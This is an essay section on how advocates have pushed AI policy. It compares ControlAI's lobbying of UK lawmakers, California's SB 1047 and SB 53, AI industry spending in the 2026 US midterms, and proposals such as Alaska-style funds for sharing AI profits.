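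### The cases side by side

| Case | Main resistance | Persuaded first | What produced the decision | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rural electrification | Private utilities | Federal officials | Executive order, cheap loans, farmers joining cooperatives | Most farms, those near the grid first |
| Green Revolution in India | Finance ministry, critics on the left | Foundations and ministers | Drought and pressure from the US | Food buyers, and farmers with water and credit |
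| HIV medicines | Drug companies, then South Africa's government | Activists and patients | Generic competition, court cases, US funding | Patients in poor countries |
| GM crops in Europe | Campaigners and consumers | The public | Supermarkets, then national governments | People who wanted to avoid GM food |
| Norway's fund | Oil companies, and later calls to spend more | Officials and party leaders | Laws with broad party support | Residents, through public services |
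| Alaska's fund and dividend | Legislators | A governor and a few allies | A public vote for the fund, a governor's threats for the dividend | Nearly all residents, but less since 2016 |

Elites moved first in four of the six cases, but this doesn't show that persuading elites works twice as often. These cases are famous mostly because something large happened. Failures are rarely recorded, such as when a minister ignored a good plan for sharing a windfall or no newspaper reported a petition. Without them, we can't calculate how often either approach succeeds. The successes may also have depended on luck. Groh and Erickson (2012), in *The Improbable but True Story of How the Alaska Permanent Fund*, attribute the fund and its dividend to an unusual combination of circumstances.

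A fairer test would start with a complete list, such as every country or state that found oil after 1950, and record who proposed sharing the income and what became of each proposal. Hammond's career suggests what such a list might contain. He proposed a common fund with equal shares first to the voters of Bristol Bay, then to Alaska Natives when they received $900 million in a 1971 land settlement, and finally to the state. The first two proposals failed, and few people outside Alaska have heard of them.

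## What campaigns over AI policy have shown

Jay Hammond took his plan for a shared fund to both voters and politicians before it succeeded. AI policy advocates still disagree about which group to approach. Most of their campaigns aim to prevent harm rather than to share a company's profits.

### The dispute among advocates

The online essay *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* argues for concentrating on policymakers and experts. Lobbying them is quicker than changing the opinions of millions of voters, which matters if AI may become dangerous within a few years. A small audience can also discuss a technical subject more accurately, because false claims spread easily in a mass debate. The biggest risk the essay describes is partisan division, since cooperating with one party would become harder if the other adopted AI safety as its cause. Governments have also dealt with some dangers,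 such as biological weapons and asteroids, without the public demanding it.

Supporters of public campaigns reply that officials need an incentive to regulate AI. A legislator who does so makes enemies in a rich industry, and needs voters who will notice and approve. AI companies will also talk to the public anyway, so advocates who stay quiet leave the subject to them. The essay partly agrees, accepting that AI has already become somewhat partisan and that climate activism has arguably succeeded even though the danger from climate change lay mainly in the future.

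Other advocates work privately with ministers' advisers and civil servants, and think much of the most effective advocacy goes unseen because it is private. They point to France, where the president dominates the government and EU law already covers much of AI. Two or three people in the executive may matter more there than most of parliament. Someone who helps those people with whatever they are working on may later be the person they call about AI.

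Critics of advising officials privately object that outsiders can't see when it goes badly, so nobody corrects it. One clumsy adviser could put the few officials who matter off the subject, and an election can remove every contact at once. Advisers who judge themselves by how often official documents repeat their wording will also tend to choose wording that officials already accept, as Hayek worried would happen to people who tried to stay "practical". Advisers answer that a modest rule, such as compulsory reporting of accidents, can pass when a ban can't. Some also acknowledge that public pressure may have made officials willing to see them.

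Some arguments for avoiding the public are weaker when the goal is sharing gains. Unlike asteroid defence, a tax on AI profits takes income from someone, and parties already fight over taxes, so keeping it out of the news would do little to keep it non-partisan. A yearly payment is also much easier to explain than the risk of human extinction. The argument about accuracy still applies, particularly to the clauses that define a taxable profit.

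### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses any human's abilities. Its staff brief British legislators, usually one at a time, and ask them to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. García Martínez, a staff member, recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first MPs and assistants to see the statement said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

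By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's campaign statement, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time staff did the parliamentary work. Of the politicians they met who hadn't already supported the campaign, about 48.5 per cent signed. These figures come from an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. ControlAI also commented on a draft. The two disclose this conflict of interest and conclude that more money for ControlAI's outreach is probably among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

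The 48.5 per cent rate is close to the invented comparison's 40 officials in every 100. However, it covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more open to the argument than those who ignored the invitation. ControlAI also had no control group of similar politicians it left alone, so some signatories might have reached the same view from the news. ControlAI could test this by approaching a randomly chosen half of the remaining MPs first and comparing what the two halves say about AI in the following months.

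The assessment has no control group, so it compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The table shows three of those eight. The last two columns are ratios calculated from the assessment's figures.

| Campaign | Politicians recruited | Time | Per year | Per parliamentary worker per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 22 to 45 |
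| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 17 to 29 |
| The Big Ask (climate) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 6 to 12 |

The assessment ranks ControlAI's method among the most efficient and says it produced more supporters per worker than Zero Hour's pressure from constituents. The figures don't establish that difference. Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament, so its number of supporters per worker is a range, and ControlAI's rate falls within it. The table also leaves out the unpaid work of Zero Hour's roughly 75,000 registered supporters.

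How fast ControlAI recruited supporters also depends on which politicians are counted and from what date. The People's Pledge recruited 87 MPs in a year. ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters are split almost equally between the Commons and the unelected House of Lords, so it recruited about 46 MPs in well over a year. The assessment counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024. Counting from September lowers the rate from 94 politicians a year to about 75. That is still fast for a campaign that began without contacts in Parliament, on a subject most members had barely considered.

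García Martínez found the first ten supporters the hardest to get. Once there were 40 or 50, they began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. This resembles Zelizer's finding that positions spread from briefed legislators to others. It also means a campaign's results in its first few months may be a poor guide to what it could achieve later.

ControlAI also enlisted the public, and its British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails. According to the assessment, these led to five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, whereas about one in two meetings led to a signature. But García Martínez thinks the emails also made MPs more aware of the problem, so some may have led to meetings. If so, counting only direct signatures understates the emails' effect.

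The AI industry was talking to more powerful people than ControlAI was. Between late 2024 and late 2025, ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with companies and others who favoured the industry's position, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is imperfect because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, and MPs don't have to disclose their meetings. Still, although an MP can sign a statement quickly, ministers largely decide which bills get time in Parliament.

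### A campaign that ended in a law

The Big Ask campaign shows how much support it took to turn a public demand into law. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, launched it in May 2005 to demand a law binding Britain to cut its greenhouse gas emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined the coalition, and 412 MPs, or 64 per cent, signed a parliamentary motion. The government announced a bill 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008.

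An MP risks very little by signing such a motion, probably less than by signing a statement about extinction. But the 412 signatures were a majority of the Commons, and many of the MPs who signed had constituents' letters to answer. The opposition leader, David Cameron, also backed the campaign, so the government was in danger of looking less green than the Conservatives. Friends of the Earth had influence inside government too. Bryony Worthington, who had worked on the campaign, joined the team of officials drafting the bill.

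The public demand and the expert drafting both seem to have mattered, though we can't tell from one success how much each contributed. Friends of the Earth also had advantages over ControlAI, because it had well over 100 staff and most people had heard of climate change before its campaign began.

### What became of the amendment and the bill

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill. The amendment would have let ministers acquire the power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and Computer Weekly described it as a "kill switch". ControlAI helped draft it, and MPs from three parties sponsored it.

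The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Labour MPs speaking in favour. But MPs did not vote on it. They voted on three other amendments, rejected them all and passed the bill, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

The idea may have had some influence anyway. In September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security. But the ministers may equally have been reacting to the US government, which in June had stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. MPs mentioned that decision in the debate.

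Sobel introduced a stronger bill on 8 September. It would ban the development and use of superintelligence in Britain, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill and that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

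The bill's next debate was due on 13 November. On 18 November, another MP, Ben Lake, was still calling for rules on advanced AI. He was due to lead a debate that *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described as the first in the Commons on the subject. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found the government struggling to agree on how far any rules should go.

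In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders planned a similar ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) treats the American and British efforts as parts of one movement. Pinsent Masons thought the American bill was unlikely to get far because it conflicted with the Trump administration's support for AI development.

ControlAI has therefore moved from private meetings to proposed laws in less than two years, but it hasn't won over the government. Its supporters also differ greatly in what they can do. Sobel proposed the amendment and introduced the bill, and chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, while many other signatories have only added their names. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a new law and a single AI regulator. The committee might have wanted both without ControlAI, but an organisation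 choosing whom to brief should probably give much more time to committee chairs than to members who can offer only a signature.

None of these measures would share AI's gains, and an MP who supports the power to shut down a data centre may still oppose a tax on its owner.

### What voters think, and what they will fight over

American voters are wary of AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

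These answers don't show how much AI matters to people when they vote. The Gallup question also combines safety with data security, a more familiar worry, so it doesn't show that 80 per cent would back any particular bill.

Data centres have turned a vague worry into local disputes. Residents complain about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $98 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, though developers may have built some of them elsewhere. Britain has similar disputes. Melanie Ward, one of the MPs who spoke for the kill switch, used the same speech to support villagers in Fife who oppose a large data centre beside their homes.

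The public should be strong on this kind of issue, because residents need only agree to refuse. They could also use that power to bargain for a share of the gains. Suppose a company expects to earn $50 million a year more at one site than at its next-best site. A county of 50,000 people that can refuse a permit could ask for almost all of that, or nearly $1,000 per resident each year, as taxes or cheaper electricity. If a neighbouring county has an equally good site, the company can go there instead, so the first county can ask for very little.

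Counties and states weaken each other's bargaining position when they compete for data centres. Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax to attract them. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest groups of data centres, has done better. Taxes on its data centres pay for a large part of the county's budget and have helped it lower the tax rate on homes. But Loudoun had more to bargain with than most counties because its internet connections are unusually good. Local benefits like these also don't help people who live far from any data centre.

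### Industry money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections, mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, put the combined spending of the AI and cryptocurrency industries at $250 million. The industries' side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the next day. The groups had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones.

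AI super PACs lost their largest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, a group that supports AI regulation, called the results "a crushing blow". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to data centres had helped to shape important races, and that the Democrats won control of Congress.

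The losses don't prove that voters punished AI companies. The president's party usually loses seats in these elections, so many of the Republicans might have lost whoever backed them. Kalla and Broockman also found in experiments that contact close to a general election changes very few votes, so the money may have had little effect in either direction. White's totals also combine AI with cryptocurrency, an industry that had its own disputes with Congress.

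A super PAC can also influence politicians without changing any votes. A member of Congress who fears a $10 million advertising campaign may drop a bill before anyone hears of it. These results should make that threat less frightening. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the groups had already begun to change their tactics before the vote because of hostility from both parties.

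However, White (2026) notes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the groups also backed candidates who were always going to win. That spending probably changed no results, but it may still make the winners more receptive to a company's lobbyists. Even if voters who dislike data centres remove a candidate in November, the industry can lobby the successor every month for the next two years.

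### How California passed a safety law

California State Senator Scott Wiener tried twice to pass an AI safety law, and comparing the attempts shows who persuaded whom. His first bill, SB 1047, proposed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut the models down. It would also have exposed them to lawsuits over severe harm. Hollywood actors and their union supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress from California opposed it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

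Newsom objected that the bill concentrated on the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. He sought advice from a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist who had opposed the bill. Their final report in June 2025 favoured openness about safety practices, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting accidents. Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow that advice.

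Republicans in Congress nearly blocked California's bill, SB 53, by putting a long ban on state AI regulation into a federal budget bill. Governors and state legislators from both parties objected, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed an earlier AI bill, SB 1047.

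California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It protects employees who raise concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It leaves out SB 1047's rules on shutting models down and the provisions that would have exposed developers to lawsuits. Several companies already published safety plans, so the new duties burden them much less than SB 1047 would have.

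The governor's veto changed the legislator's proposal, and the experts gave both men a version they could accept. Persuasion among elites therefore explains most of the final text. The public's influence is harder to judge. Popular support didn't save SB 1047, but the attention the bill attracted made it awkward for Newsom to do nothing after his veto, and companies had reason to accept a mild law if they feared a stricter one. Similarly, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

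SB 53 takes one small step towards sharing by setting up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and smaller organisations access to the expensive machines that AI needs. The law's safety duties took effect without large sums of public money, but CalCompute can't operate until legislators fund it, so its supporters would have to win again in a budget. Even then, it would only provide access to people able to use such machines, and wouldn't give everyone a share of the income from AI.

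### Proposals to share the gains

Plans to share AI's profits have advanced much less than safety rules. In 2021, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, published one of the most detailed plans. Large companies would owe a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent of their market value, paid in shares to an American Equity Fund. Private land would be taxed at the same rate. Every adult citizen would receive a yearly payment in money and company shares.

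Under that plan, a company worth $1 trillion would hand over $25 billion in shares each year, or $100 for each of 250 million adults. If the fund kept the shares instead of distributing them, it would own about 22 per cent of the company after ten years. The tax would be harder to avoid than a tax on profits, because a company can move profit to a foreign subsidiary much more easily than it can hide its market value. But investors' holdings would shrink every year, which gives them a strong reason to resist.

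Politicians have made smaller proposals. In September 2025 Senator Mark Kelly suggested an AI Horizon Fund, which AI companies would help finance, to pay for things like retraining and better infrastructure. A month later, Sanders called for a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. Anthropic published a list of ideas that included taxes on AI use and public investment funds, but it presented them as subjects for research and didn't endorse all of them. None of these plans has become law.

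The United States government has shown that it can quickly take a stake in a technology company if the president wants one. In August 2025 it acquired about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants that Intel already expected to receive. Two weeks earlier, President Donald Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. Neither Congress nor a public campaign had asked for the deal.

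But public ownership doesn't guarantee that the benefits are broadly shared. No rule entitles citizens to Intel's dividends or to the proceeds if the government sells, and a later president could sell the shares to cover a deficit. Few voters would notice, because nobody would lose a cheque. An official persuaded to buy such a stake has done only half of what Hammond did in Alaska. Advocates would still need a law setting out who receives the money, which would probably require much wider support.

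Data centres already attract public attention, but somebody still has to write a detailed plan for sharing the income. If advocates can get sympathetic legislators to introduce such a plan as a bill, opponents of a local data centre might be among its first supporters, or they might equally decide that they only want to stop the data centre.

### Company leaders as an audience

The heads of AI companies can share some gains without any law, by lowering prices or giving away stock. They already know the arguments about risk, as the contributor who rated audiences for AI safety noted. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. ControlAI's statement for British politicians begins by citing it. All three kept building more powerful models, and each could argue that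 stopping alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead.

OpenAI's promise to share its profits shows how incentives can change a commitment. In 2019, OpenAI created a company to raise money and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Any returns above investors' caps were to go to the company's non-profit parent, whose mission is to benefit all of humanity. The company came to need far more money, and investors wanted ordinary shares. A reorganisation in October 2025 removed the caps and gave the non-profit about 26 per cent of the company.

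Which arrangement is more generous depends on how rich the company becomes. Suppose the old limits would have let investors take $500 billion in total (an invented figure).

| Total paid out by the company | Non-profit's share under the limits | Non-profit's share at 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

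The new arrangement gives the non-profit more if the company is only moderately successful, but the old one would have given it much more under enormous abundance, the case it was designed for. The non-profit would receive additional shares if the company's share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years, so the last row of the table somewhat understates its gain. In either case, the money would go to a foundation that decides how to spend it, and no citizen would have a right to a payment.

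Officials got OpenAI to drop the part of its restructuring plan that would have ended the non-profit's control of the company. Former employees and charities had objected publicly, and their objections carried more weight because the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have taken the company to court. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

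Company leaders also disagree with each other. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's side in early 2026. A legislator who wants a safety law can therefore cite one company's support when another claims the law is unworkable, as Wiener could with Anthropic's endorsement.

That division may disappear if the proposal is a tax on AI profits. A safety rule that Anthropic already follows costs it little and may cost its rivals more, whereas a tax would take money from all of them. Advocates could test a company leader's support for sharing by asking for a commitment that would be hard to withdraw, such as placing shares now in a fund the company doesn't control. A leader who agrees with the idea but refuses every binding version of it probably already understands the argument,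 so explaining it further is unlikely to help.
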